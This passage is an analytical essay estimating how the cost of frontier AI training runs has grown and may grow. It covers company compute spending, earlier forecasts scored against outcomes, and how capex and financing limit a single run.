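Anthropic's delay was longer, and no incident prompted it. On 30 November, the company announced that it had put off pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). In September, Amodei had called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing the risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Anthropic was not short of cash: it had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public 11 days before the announcement, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller-scale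 research continued and will make up for some of the lost time.

Pauses this short have little effect on a long-run forecast. If the cost of the largest run grows 2.4x a year, a six-week delay leaves a developer about 10% below the trend. If the developer lost six weeks every year, the cost would still grow about 2.2x a year. To bring growth down to Cotra's 1.41x, it would have to pause for more than seven months every year. Pausing doesn't save much money either, because the developer still has to pay for its chips and can use them for customers or smaller experiments. OpenAI reported that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

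Rivals limit how long one company can hold back. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

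A law would bind rivals as well. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block training that poses an unacceptable risk, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He prefers capability thresholds to compute caps, and he proposes no specific values. Under a fixed cap on FLOP, the most a developer could usefully spend on a run would fall as hardware got cheaper, halving every 2.5 years at the rate Cotra assumed. A capability threshold sets no dollar limit, so a developer could keep increasing its training budget as long as its safety measures kept up. If they didn't, the largest permitted run could stop growing at any level of spending, even if investors were willing to pay for more. A forecaster should therefore give such a law its own probability instead of slightly lowering the growth rate.

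## What developers have spent, and how the forecasts fared

Cottier and colleagues measured 2.4x yearly growth in training costs, which supports the case for faster growth, but their data end in 2023. Since then, outsiders have learned less about the cost of single training runs and much more about companies' total compute bills.

### Growth of 2.4x a year

Cottier and colleagues began with a database of 796 notable models and selected 276 that had an estimate of training compute and came out between October 2015 and the end of 2023. Of these, 41 ranked among the ten largest by compute when they were released.

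They estimated the cost of each final training run using a second dataset of 52 purchase prices and 90 rental prices for 24 kinds of chip. Then they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost over time, so the slope gives a constant yearly growth factor.

| Method | Models | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware plus energy | 41 | 2.4x | 2.0x to 2.9x |
| The same, without models trained on Google's own chips | 22 | 3.0x | 2.4x to 3.7x |
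| Rental prices | 36 | 2.5x | 2.1x to 3.1x |

Rental prices give nearly the same growth rate as amortised costs, because doubling every cost raises the line without making it steeper.

The largest uncertainty is the cost of Google's TPU chips. Google rents some of them out but has never sold any, so they have no purchase price. Cottier and colleagues estimated what each TPU cost to manufacture and what Google could have charged for it, based on the prices of similar chips. For the TPU v4, these estimates were about $2,200 and $12,100, and they used the geometric mean, about $5,200. Google trained Gemini Ultra on these chips, at an estimated cost of $30 million. That estimate would fall to about $15 million using the manufacturing cost and rise to about $65 million using the estimated market price, which would make Gemini Ultra, rather than GPT-4, the most expensive model in the data.

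Growth is slower when the sample includes TPUs, probably in part because the estimated cost of a TPU stays between $5,000 and $5,500 through four generations. Nvidia's A100, by contrast, cost about 2.6 times as much as its P100. If Google's costs rose from one generation to the next, the true growth rate is closer to 3x.

The trend line explains 58% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, so individual models can lie far from it. Cottier and colleagues nevertheless extended the trend from GPT-4 ($40 million, March 2023) and predicted a run costing about $1 billion by the start of 2027. With the low and high ends of their growth interval, the same calculation gives $560 million and $2.3 billion.

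OpenAI's Sam Altman said training GPT-4 cost "more than" $100 million, according to Fortune (2024). This need not contradict the $40 million estimate, which covers only the final training run. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware for GPT-4's whole development, including experiments, cost $90 million, not counting salaries, and Altman may have been referring to that broader total.

### The most expensive run since GPT-4

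No developer has published what it paid for a final training run in 2025 or 2026. The highest outside estimate is Epoch AI's median of $490 million for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch got the same median whether it estimated the rental cost, at $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour, or the amortised cost, including about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

At those rental prices, $490 million buys about 240 million H100-hours, or 100,000 chips running for 100 days. The agreement between the two methods supports the prices used but not the estimated amount of computing. If xAI used twice as many chip-hours as Epoch AI thinks, both estimates are half the true cost.

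For 2024, the best candidate is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at about $400 million. OpenAI released it in February 2025, but Epoch AI counted the final runs of models released up to March 2025 towards the company's 2024 spending.

From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the cost of the most expensive run rose about twelvefold in a little over two years, or 2.9x a year. The trend of 2.4x a year would have put the cost at only about $300 million by July 2025. But a growth rate calculated from two models is sensitive to errors in either estimate. If one estimate is 50% too high and the other is too low by the same factor, the true rate could be as low as 2.1x or as high as 4.2x.

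More recent data suggest slower growth. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to chart the record cost of a training run up to July 2026. The record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, so it had grown about 2x a year since 2023. Had it kept to the 2.4x-a-year trend, it would have been about $720 million. Grok 4 may therefore have held the record for a year.

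The apparent slowdown could also come from missing data. The chart includes only models whose cost someone has estimated, and Epoch AI has had little data on the training compute of closed frontier models since early 2025, so an expensive run by OpenAI or Anthropic might not appear. The $490 million record is best read as a lower limit on the cost of the largest run so far.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic pay for computing

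Company totals are better documented, although they also include experiments and service to users.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | | $433 million |
| 2024 | just under $7 billion | about $2.4 billion |
| 2025 | about $16 billion | $7.33 billion |
| 2026 | $50 billion planned | about $18.8 billion in the first nine months |

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the $50 billion figure in court in May 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026), he also said the company had spent roughly $30 million on computing in 2017. Growth from $30 million to $50 billion over nine years averages about 2.3x a year, though it has been faster recently.

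The $16 billion figure for 2025 comes from press reports, but Epoch AI has partly checked it against the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres. OpenAI disclosed that this capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. It got a broadly similar amount of computing for 2025 by dividing the reported spending by plausible rental prices. Counting the computing Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models might add about 25%.

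It is less certain whether OpenAI will spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. On 1 December, Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the company's spending had risen sharply in the second half of the year. Cash burn is the amount by which spending exceeds income, so the figure doesn't show how much OpenAI spent on compute, but it doesn't suggest that the company has cut back.

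Anthropic's figures are firmer because most of them come from its prospectus, though the $433 million for 2023 comes from Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) reports that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure tripled in 2025, which implies about $2.4 billion for 2024. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) adds that the total for the first nine months of 2026 was $14.4 billion higher than a year earlier, a rise of 329%. That implies an increase from about $4.4 billion to $18.8 billion.

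Subtracting the first-half figures leaves about $2 billion for the third quarter of 2025 and $9.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, nearly five times as much. Anthropic's spending rose unevenly in between. It was about $3 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and, according to reports that Epoch AI cites, about the same in the first quarter of 2026, then $6 billion in the second.

Anthropic's computing costs are likely to jump again. The company rents Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI, which was formed when SpaceX absorbed xAI. Tom's Hardware puts the price at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. At that rate, this contract alone would cost almost as much per quarter as all of Anthropic's computing did in the third quarter.

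In November 2026, Epoch AI published yearly growth rates of 4x for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. Part of the gap is catch-up, since Anthropic started from a much smaller base. Some of the recent growth in spending also reflects higher prices rather than more computing, because Anthropic buys short-term computing when demand exceeds its reserved capacity, and that typically costs more per unit.

The two companies in the table may not be the two largest spenders. Google and Meta don't publish comparable spending figures for their AI laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so it may have had more computing power than OpenAI.

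### The forecasts beside the record

The table compares each forecast with the best estimate available in December 2026. It lists forecasts for single training runs first, then one forecast for the hardware in a single cluster and one for a company's total compute spending. Most of the training-run costs are either amortised or rental costs, which can differ by a factor of two, so small forecast errors mean little.

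| Forecast | Date made | What it predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One run:** Cotra | 2020 | $1 billion in 2025 | Highest estimate $490 million |
| Cotra, conservative | 2020 | $300 million in 2025 | Highest estimate $490 million |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | $35 million in 2024 | About $400 million |
| Epoch AI, past trend | 2023 | $60 million in 2025 | Highest estimate $490 million |
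| Epoch AI, best guess | 2023 | $380 million in 2025 | Highest estimate $490 million |
| Amodei | 2023 | Over $1 billion in 2024, perhaps $10 billion by 2025 | About $400 million in 2024, $490 million in 2025 |
| Cottier and colleagues | 2024 | About $1 billion by the start of 2027 | No estimate that high by July 2026 |
| **One cluster:** Aschenbrenner | 2024 | About 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 | xAI planned 1.4 million at Colossus 2 |
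| **One company:** Dean | 2025 | $16 billion in 2025, $40 billion in 2026 | OpenAI: about $16 billion, then $50 billion planned |

The superforecasters made the clearest error, with a forecast that was too low by a factor of 11 only two years ahead. Cotra's forecast, five years ahead, was too high by a factor of two before adjusting for inflation. The superforecasters also expected spending to grow slowly, which made their error much larger over time. GPT-4.5 probably cost more in 2024 than the most expensive training run they expected by 2050.

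Epoch AI's best guess for 2025 did well because its researchers overrode their own trend. This supports their judgement about the starting cost, but the growth rate they paired with it, 1.58x a year, has barely been tested.

Amodei's forecast was the furthest above recorded costs, even though he had inside knowledge of a developer's plans. Fortune reports that in August 2023 he expected models costing over $1 billion in 2024 and said that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model." By April 2024 he had lowered his 2024 figure to close to $1 billion. Cottier and colleagues took this to mean an amortised cost, and by that measure the $10 billion forecast was 20 times too high. If he meant the purchase price of the hardware, the forecast looks much more accurate, since xAI trained Grok 4 at Colossus, whose second phase alone needed nearly $10 billion of hardware.

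Dean's figure for 2025 was almost exactly right, but his task was easier because he published in spring 2025, when part of that year's spending had already happened, and because a company's total spending is easier to predict than how it will divide the money. OpenAI could have afforded the $15 billion run in his scenario from a $50 billion budget, but no published evidence shows that it or anyone else started a run that large.

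Aschenbrenner forecast how much hardware a company could gather in one place. xAI's two Colossus sites together had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that xAI was aiming for around 1.4 million at the second site alone. If xAI reaches that target on time, Aschenbrenner will have been right about the size of the cluster. But xAI has rented part of the site to Anthropic, so a single training run might not use all of it.

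### Did anyone complete Cotra's $1 billion run?

Cotra's forecast is harder to score than it looks in the table because it includes unreleased models and is in 2020 dollars. US consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2020 and 2025, so a training run would have needed to cost about $1.24 billion in 2025 dollars to match the forecast. Grok 4's training cost about 40% of that.

Cotra's two shorter-term predictions were also a little high. She thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020. Fortune cites an estimate of $4.6 million for GPT-3, the best-known model of that year. For her to be right, an unreleased model would have had to cost more than four times as much, and she thought a multiple of two to eight was plausible. She expected an $80 million run by the end of 2021. GPT-4 probably cost about that much at rental prices, but OpenAI trained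 it in 2022.

Her forecast for 2025 would be correct if some company had secretly trained a model that met her threshold, which would have required the same multiplier, 2.5 times the cost of Grok 4. OpenAI could have paid for such a model with about 8% of its 2025 compute spending, and Google also had the hardware to train one.

But the multiplier was more plausible in 2020, when a company like Google might have kept its largest models for its own products. By 2025, developers competed by releasing their best models to customers, usually within months of training them. A run that ended in 2025 would therefore probably have led to a release by mid-2026, and no model with an estimated cost above $1 billion had appeared by then. This evidence is weak, because outsiders can't estimate the cost of most closed models. Still, it makes a $1 billion run unlikely by the start of 2025 and somewhat less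 likely than not by the end of that year.

Cotra's forecast was more accurate for compute than for spending. In 2020 she expected the 2025 run to use 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 used about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, if its 240 million H100-hours ran at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. She had overestimated both the budget and the price of computing, and the two errors nearly cancelled. Her 2022 correction to prices would have made the compute forecast worse, because it assumed about four times as many FLOP per dollar as these figures imply for Grok 4.

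### What the scores are evidence of

If Cotra's path starts from Grok 4's cost, about $390 million in 2020 dollars, spending reaches 1% of GDP in about 2045 instead of 2042. If spending grows from that start at 2.4x a year instead of 1.41x, it reaches 1% in about 2033.

Spending so far provides little evidence about which of those growth rates will hold. Cotra's two-year doubling begins in 2025, so only about a year of data can test it. Faster growth before 2025 doesn't refute it, because she expected growth to slow. After one year, spending that grows 2.4x annually is only 1.7 times as high as spending that grows 1.41x, which is less than the difference between two reasonable ways of costing a run. After three years it is almost five times as high, so reliable estimates for the largest runs of 2028 could distinguish between the two rates.

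Her conditional forecast of what developers would pay for a good chance of success could still be right even if spending stalled because they lost confidence. The superforecasters' forecast was unconditional, so the spending record is direct evidence against it.

These results are little evidence about the ceiling, because spending so far has been too low to distinguish a ceiling of 0.1% of US GDP from one of 3%. One percent of US GDP is more than 600 times the estimated cost of Grok 4. Even OpenAI's entire planned compute spending for 2026 is only about 0.16% of US GDP.

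Forecasters might detect the ceiling early if growth slowed as spending approached it, but a slowdown at today's level would more likely have another cause, such as a shortage of chips, a pause for safety, or a decision to spend more on experiments and less on one large run. Fast growth is also weak evidence of a high ceiling, because spending could triple every year until it reached the ceiling and then stop growing.

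## How much of a budget reaches one training run

A developer can change the cost of its largest training run tenfold without changing its total budget, just by dividing the budget differently. Forecasts that put a ceiling on AI spending therefore need one more number before they can put a ceiling on a single run:

*cost of one run = total AI spending × share that goes to the run*

If the largest training run stays at the same small share of total spending, its cost stops growing when total spending reaches its ceiling. If that share rises, the cost of the largest run can keep growing for years after total spending has levelled off.

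### Final runs and the work before them

The best evidence on the share of a budget that reaches one training run comes from OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The two Chinese companies disclosed their R&D compute spending when they sold stock in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Denain and Wu compared them with OpenAI.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
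|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The two Chinese companies published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the FLOP behind each one and price the computing at rental rates. They matched each company's spending with the models it released one quarter later, because a developer pays for computing some months before a release. They drew 50,000 random combinations of chip utilisation, rental price and uncertain FLOP counts to test how much the result could vary. OpenAI's share comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate of about $500 million for final runs.

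MiniMax's high share depends largely on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu's median estimate of its cost is $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, which is a little too low because the total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high, because the company reported only what it paid outside suppliers and left out research on its own hardware.

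The shares also measure dollars rather than FLOP, and final runs use chips more efficiently than experiments, which involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If experiments achieve half the utilisation of a final run, a final run that takes 10% of the spending gets 18% of the FLOP.

All three percentages cover every final training run in the period. GPT-4.5 alone cost about $400 million, or 8% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending for 2024, and Hailuo 02 alone took roughly a tenth of MiniMax's.

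A frontier developer has reason to spend more on experiments than a follower does, because it has to find out which of many plausible research directions work at scale. A follower can read publications, hear rumours, study how a leading model behaves or train on its output, as Anthropic says MiniMax did with more than 13 million exchanges extracted from Claude. Sometimes a follower only needs to know that something is possible. However, Z.ai is also a follower, and its share is close to OpenAI's, as MiniMax's would be without Hailuo. The theory is sensible, but the evidence from these three companies does little to confirm it.

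### Research against service to users

Final training runs share a company's compute with experiments and customer use. About three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending went to R&D in 2024. In 2025 the share was about half, or $8 billion of $16.3 billion, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). That $8 billion was less than half of the $19 billion OpenAI reported in R&D expenses that year.

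Anthropic has instead shifted its compute spending toward R&D. It spent about 60% of its compute budget on R&D in 2025, and Tom's Hardware puts training, research and internal use at 66% or more in the first half of 2026. Anthropic runs its computing as one pool for all purposes, and its prospectus reports more customer demand than it can serve, so it could earn more today by training less.

Combining the two shares gives the fraction of a developer's total computing spending that goes to one training run. For OpenAI in 2024, it was about 6%. Grok 4 allows a rough check at xAI, which has fewer customers. Epoch AI estimates that xAI had about 200,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and more than 600,000 a year later. A fleet averaging 200,000 to 350,000 would supply 1.8 to 3.1 billion chip-hours a year, and Grok 4's 240 million chip-hours would be 8–14% of that.

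### The leading developers' part of the world's computing

Much of the industry's capex never reaches a frontier developer. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the computing that five American developers used at the end of 2025. The last column compares these estimates with the world's working AI chips.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
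| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4–5% |
| All five | 6.1 million | | 38–51% |

The world total is uncertain because chips take time to install. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculated that about 16 million were working if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. Epoch AI derives its figures for Google and Meta from their chip purchases, so slower installation would lower those too. The 51% figure is therefore a little too high, and the five probably had less than half.

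Google probably owns more AI computing than any other company, but about half of it goes to Google Cloud, which rents chips to outside customers and runs Gemini models for businesses. Meta uses perhaps half of its chips to recommend posts and advertisements. Smaller developers and AI for images, biology and robotics use some of the rest.

A developer's share of computing can differ from its share of spending. Google designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin, so Epoch AI thinks an H100-equivalent may cost DeepMind less than $1 an hour. Others have paid about $2 an hour to rent one, and the same training run would cost about twice as much at that price.

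### Why training runs stop getting longer

Keeping the same chips busy for longer is another way to put more money into one run. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out when this stops being worthwhile. They imagine a developer that wants the best possible model by a fixed date and has to decide when to buy its chips and start:

*computing by the deadline = budget × price-performance at the start × length of the run*

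A developer that starts a month later loses a month of training but gets better chips for its money. If price-performance grows at a continuous yearly rate *g*, the best length for a training run is 1 ÷ *g* years. For hardware, *g* is estimated at 0.28, which gives 3.6 years.

Algorithmic progress considerably shortens the best length for a training run, because a developer more or less fixes its training method at the start, even though it can add new chips halfway through. Adding the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency to *g* brought the best length down to 1.2 years. If the budget is also growing and the developer can't add chips later, it has another reason to wait, and the best length falls to 6.5 months.

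Epoch AI later updated the calculation, using improvement rates of 3x a year for algorithms and 1.35x for hardware. The continuous rates are 1.10 and 0.30, so the best length for a run is 1 ÷ 1.40 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. This version leaves out growing budgets because Epoch AI thinks engineers can add chips during a run. Algorithmic progress affects the result most. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects estimates ranging from a halving of the required compute every eight months to Amodei's guess of 4x a year, which would put the best length at about nine months and seven months respectively.

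With the same hardware budget and deadline, a training run of six months or a year yields only about 6% less effective compute than one of the best length, 8.6 months. An 18-month run yields 30% less.

In practice, developers may mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, according to a reply in the discussion of *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*. The writer still expects a limit of about a year on training runs to roughly hold, as long as hardware and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace.

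The calculation also fits badly for developers that can rent any number of chips for a few weeks. They should wait until close to their deadline and then train briefly on a great many chips. But OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing on contracts lasting several years, so it is in nearly the same position as an owner.

Since 2020, the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4x a year. Epoch AI expects it to reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Training compute for the largest models has grown 4–5x a year. If runs stopped getting longer and everything else stayed the same, compute would grow about 2.9–3.6x a year.

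The effect on cost is just as large, because a longer run costs more. The amortised cost of the largest runs would grow 1.7x a year instead of 2.4x, and would take 4.3 years instead of 2.6 to increase tenfold. That would close much of the gap with Cotra's 1.41x, without any change in investors' confidence or the supply of chips.

Developers can compensate by using more chips at once. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months, which is growth of about 3.3x a year. If a run of fixed length always used the same share of the record site, its compute would grow 3.3x a year and its cost about 2.4x a year, as fast as before. But the computing power of all AI chips sold has grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024. To keep growing at 3.3x a year, the largest site would need a rising share of the world's new chips, which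 can't continue indefinitely. Developers could also spread a run over several sites.

### From $1 trillion of capex to one run

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects capex of more than $1 trillion in 2027. Estimating the cost of one training run from that figure takes six steps.

1. **Computing that does AI work.** Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that some capex goes to data centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. Without a published breakdown, 60% and 90% are reasonable guesses for the rest.
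2. **Conversion from capex to yearly compute cost.** In the earlier example, where capex grows 70% a year to $1 trillion and chips last three years, the yearly cost is 65% of that year's capex. If they last six years, it is 39%.
3. **One developer's share of the world's computing.** OpenAI had 11–15% at the end of 2025 and was growing faster than the industry, so the range is 10–20%.
4. **R&D's share of the developer's computing.** OpenAI and Anthropic have recently given it 50–75%.
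5. **Final runs' share of R&D.** This is 10–25%.
6. **The largest run's share of all final runs.** Hailuo 02 took about 40% at MiniMax, and GPT-4.5 about 80% at OpenAI.

| Step | Low | High | Left after this step, low | Left after this step, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly AI capex | | | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| AI computing | 60% | 90% | $600 billion | $900 billion |
| **Capex to yearly compute cost** | 39% | 65% | $234 billion | $585 billion |
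| One developer | 10% | 20% | $23 billion | $117 billion |
| R&D | 50% | 75% | $12 billion | $88 billion |
| Final runs | 10% | 25% | $1.2 billion | $22 billion |
| Largest run | 40% | 80% | $0.5 billion | $18 billion |

The largest run therefore costs between 0.05% and 1.8% of capex. The ends of this range are unlikely because every guess would have to be wrong in the same direction. The geometric midpoint is 0.3%, or about $3 billion, six times the estimated cost of Grok 4. No single step accounts for most of the uncertainty, since the high value is 1.5 to 2.5 times the low one at every step. Skipping the conversion in the second step overstates the cost of the run by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6.

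The costs in the table are amortised, and at rental prices they would be about twice as high. Even then, they would be far below Cotra's ceiling of 1% of US GDP, roughly $305 billion. Using the high value at every step, a run that expensive would need capex of about $17 trillion a year, or $9 trillion if the run is priced at rental rates. Her ceiling is within reach only if one run gets a much larger share of the spending.

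### Staking the budget on one run

A developer could raise that share considerably if it believed one run would be decisive. Tom's Hardware's breakdown of Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 gives an idea of the cost. In the table, R&D includes all of the company's training, research and internal use, and the run is assumed to last six months, which is close to the best length.

| Computing given to the run | Cost of the run | What Anthropic would lose |
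|---|---|---|
| A tenth of R&D | $0.6 billion | Nothing, if this is its usual share |
| Half of R&D | $3.0 billion | Almost half of its other R&D |
| All R&D | $5.9 billion | All experiments and internal use of Claude |
| All R&D and free access | $6.6 billion | Its free users as well |
| Everything | $8.95 billion | Also $16.3 billion in revenue |

Most of the possible increase would come from computing used for experiments. Anthropic could make the run five times as large by giving up almost half of its other R&D, and ten times as large by giving up all of it. Cutting off paying customers would add only another 36% and would lose nearly $7 in revenue for each dollar of computing freed.

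At that rate, renting extra chips at several times the normal price would make more sense than turning customers away. Anthropic has already done this on a smaller scale. Sacra, an investor-research site, reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on higher-cost short-term computing in the third quarter. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of total compute spending fell from $2.08 to $1.72.

Stopping experiments would mostly hurt the developer's next model, because the current run relies on research already done. If algorithms improve 3x a year and all of the developer's progress came from its own experiments, six months without them would leave the next model needing 1.7 times as much compute. The actual loss would be smaller, since ideas also arrive from other companies. A developer that thinks the current run will be decisive has little reason to care about the next one, but if it is wrong, stopping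 experiments will have helped its rivals catch up.

Some experiments, however, protect the current run. Developers test their methods at various scales before committing to a large run, and these tests matter more when the run is ten times the usual size. Sevilla and colleagues point out that bugs can force a developer to throw away a half-finished run.

How much a developer should give up depends on what success is worth. If success is worth $1.4 trillion, as in earlier examples, moving $5.3 billion from other R&D to the run pays off when it raises the chance of success by more than 0.4 percentage points. This assumes that the research was worth what it cost. Giving up $16.3 billion in revenue would have to raise the chance by another 1.2 points, while adding much less compute. A developer would therefore cut most of its experiments well before it gave up customers.

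Practical obstacles would probably cap one run's share of the budget sooner. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held about 40% of Anthropic's computing at the end of 2025. The rest was at other sites and included chips from Google and Nvidia, which would be hard to combine in one run. Cloud partners also run some of the computing that serves a developer's customers, and the developer may be unable to move it to research. Developers also don't always use a whole cluster for one run. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024, but the largest training run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000.

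If the leading developer overcame all this and used all its chips for one run for nine months, the run would cost $18–88 billion with capex at $1 trillion, or up to about $175 billion at rental prices. No single developer could spend 1% of US GDP on one run at that level of capex. Even with the high values in the table, a run costing that much would use about 70% of the world's AI computing for nine months. At rental prices it would use 35%, slightly less than the combined share of the five largest developers at the end of 2025.

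## Who can pay: revenue, cash flow and debt

No developer has enough chips for a run costing 1% of US GDP, and someone would have to pay for them before training could start. Runs at today's cost are much easier to afford. Anthropic received about $79.4 billion from its initial public offering in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, enough for about 160 runs at Grok 4's estimated cost. The main expense is the whole fleet of chips, and the money for it comes from customers, shareholders, lenders and the hyperscalers' other businesses.

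### What customers pay

Anthropic reports its revenue in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI's figures come from unnamed people who described them to reporters, so they are less certain.

| 2026 | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic operating result | OpenAI revenue | OpenAI operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $1.0 billion profit | about $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion loss |
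| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion loss | $10 billion | $10.9 billion loss |

The OpenAI revenue figures come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and the loss figures come from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The two companies have calculated revenue differently in the past, so their combined revenue of about $27 billion for the third quarter, or $108 billion annualised, is only a rough total.

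Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months was about $104 billion, much worse than its operating result. According to Financial Express, most of the loss reflected changes in the value of convertible notes and similar liabilities. Such changes don't take cash out of the company.

Revenue growth has slowed at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter and rose 47% in the third. OpenAI told investors in October that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to a source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). It was still $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below an internal target, according to unnamed Wall Street Journal sources cited in Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*.

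Slower growth matters because Anthropic has already promised much of its future revenue to suppliers. Its amended prospectus lists $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases extending to 2045, nearly all for computing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) argues that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending.

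A rough calculation gives a lower figure of about $145 billion in revenue a year, roughly twice Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. About $800 billion of the contracts that Tom's Hardware counted end by 2036, which comes to about $80 billion a year if Anthropic pays evenly over ten years. The calculation assumes that 55% of revenue is available for computing, as in the third quarter, when other costs took about 45%. If the payments bunch up in a few years, Anthropic would need more revenue in those years.

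Whether Anthropic gets there soon depends on how fast its revenue grows, which nobody can predict well. If revenue kept growing 47% a quarter, it would reach about $317 billion annualised within a year. At 20% a quarter it would reach $141 billion, and at 5%, $82 billion.

### Selling shares

OpenAI cannot yet pay for its computing from revenue, so it depends on investors. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. In the autumn it set out to raise at least $30 billion more at $1.4 trillion, then cut the target to $15–20 billion as worries grew about the scale of AI investment. The first $11 billion arrived by 6 November, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). This is fairly direct evidence that the money available limits OpenAI's spending before its willingness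 to spend does, since it wanted more than investors would supply on its terms.

Anthropic raised money more easily in the same month. Its $81.3 billion share sale was the largest stock market debut on record, and the shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) reports that it raised another $26 billion privately from companies including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon. Several of these companies are also Anthropic's suppliers. OpenAI has raised money from suppliers too, including commitments in February of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia.

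Selling shares could in principle pay for a run at Cotra's ceiling. If a company worth $1.25 trillion sold $305 billion of new shares, the buyers would own just under 20% of it. But the sale would raise almost four times as much as Anthropic's record debut, and investors would have to accept most of the money going into a single computation.

The amount a company can raise this way also depends on the market. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth $2 trillion in early October, but were discussing $1.2–1.3 trillion by November, after technology shares fell. The same 20% stake would have raised 35–40% less, even though Anthropic's computing needs hadn't changed.

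Cotra guessed in 2020 that a large technology company could borrow 10–50% of its market value for a transformative project. Anthropic closed its first day of trading at about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting staff options and similar rights. By her estimate, the lower valuation would let it borrow $130–650 billion. Nobody has tested this, because Anthropic's largest known borrowing arrangements total only about $50 billion, and suppliers guarantee most of that.

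### The hyperscalers' spare cash runs out

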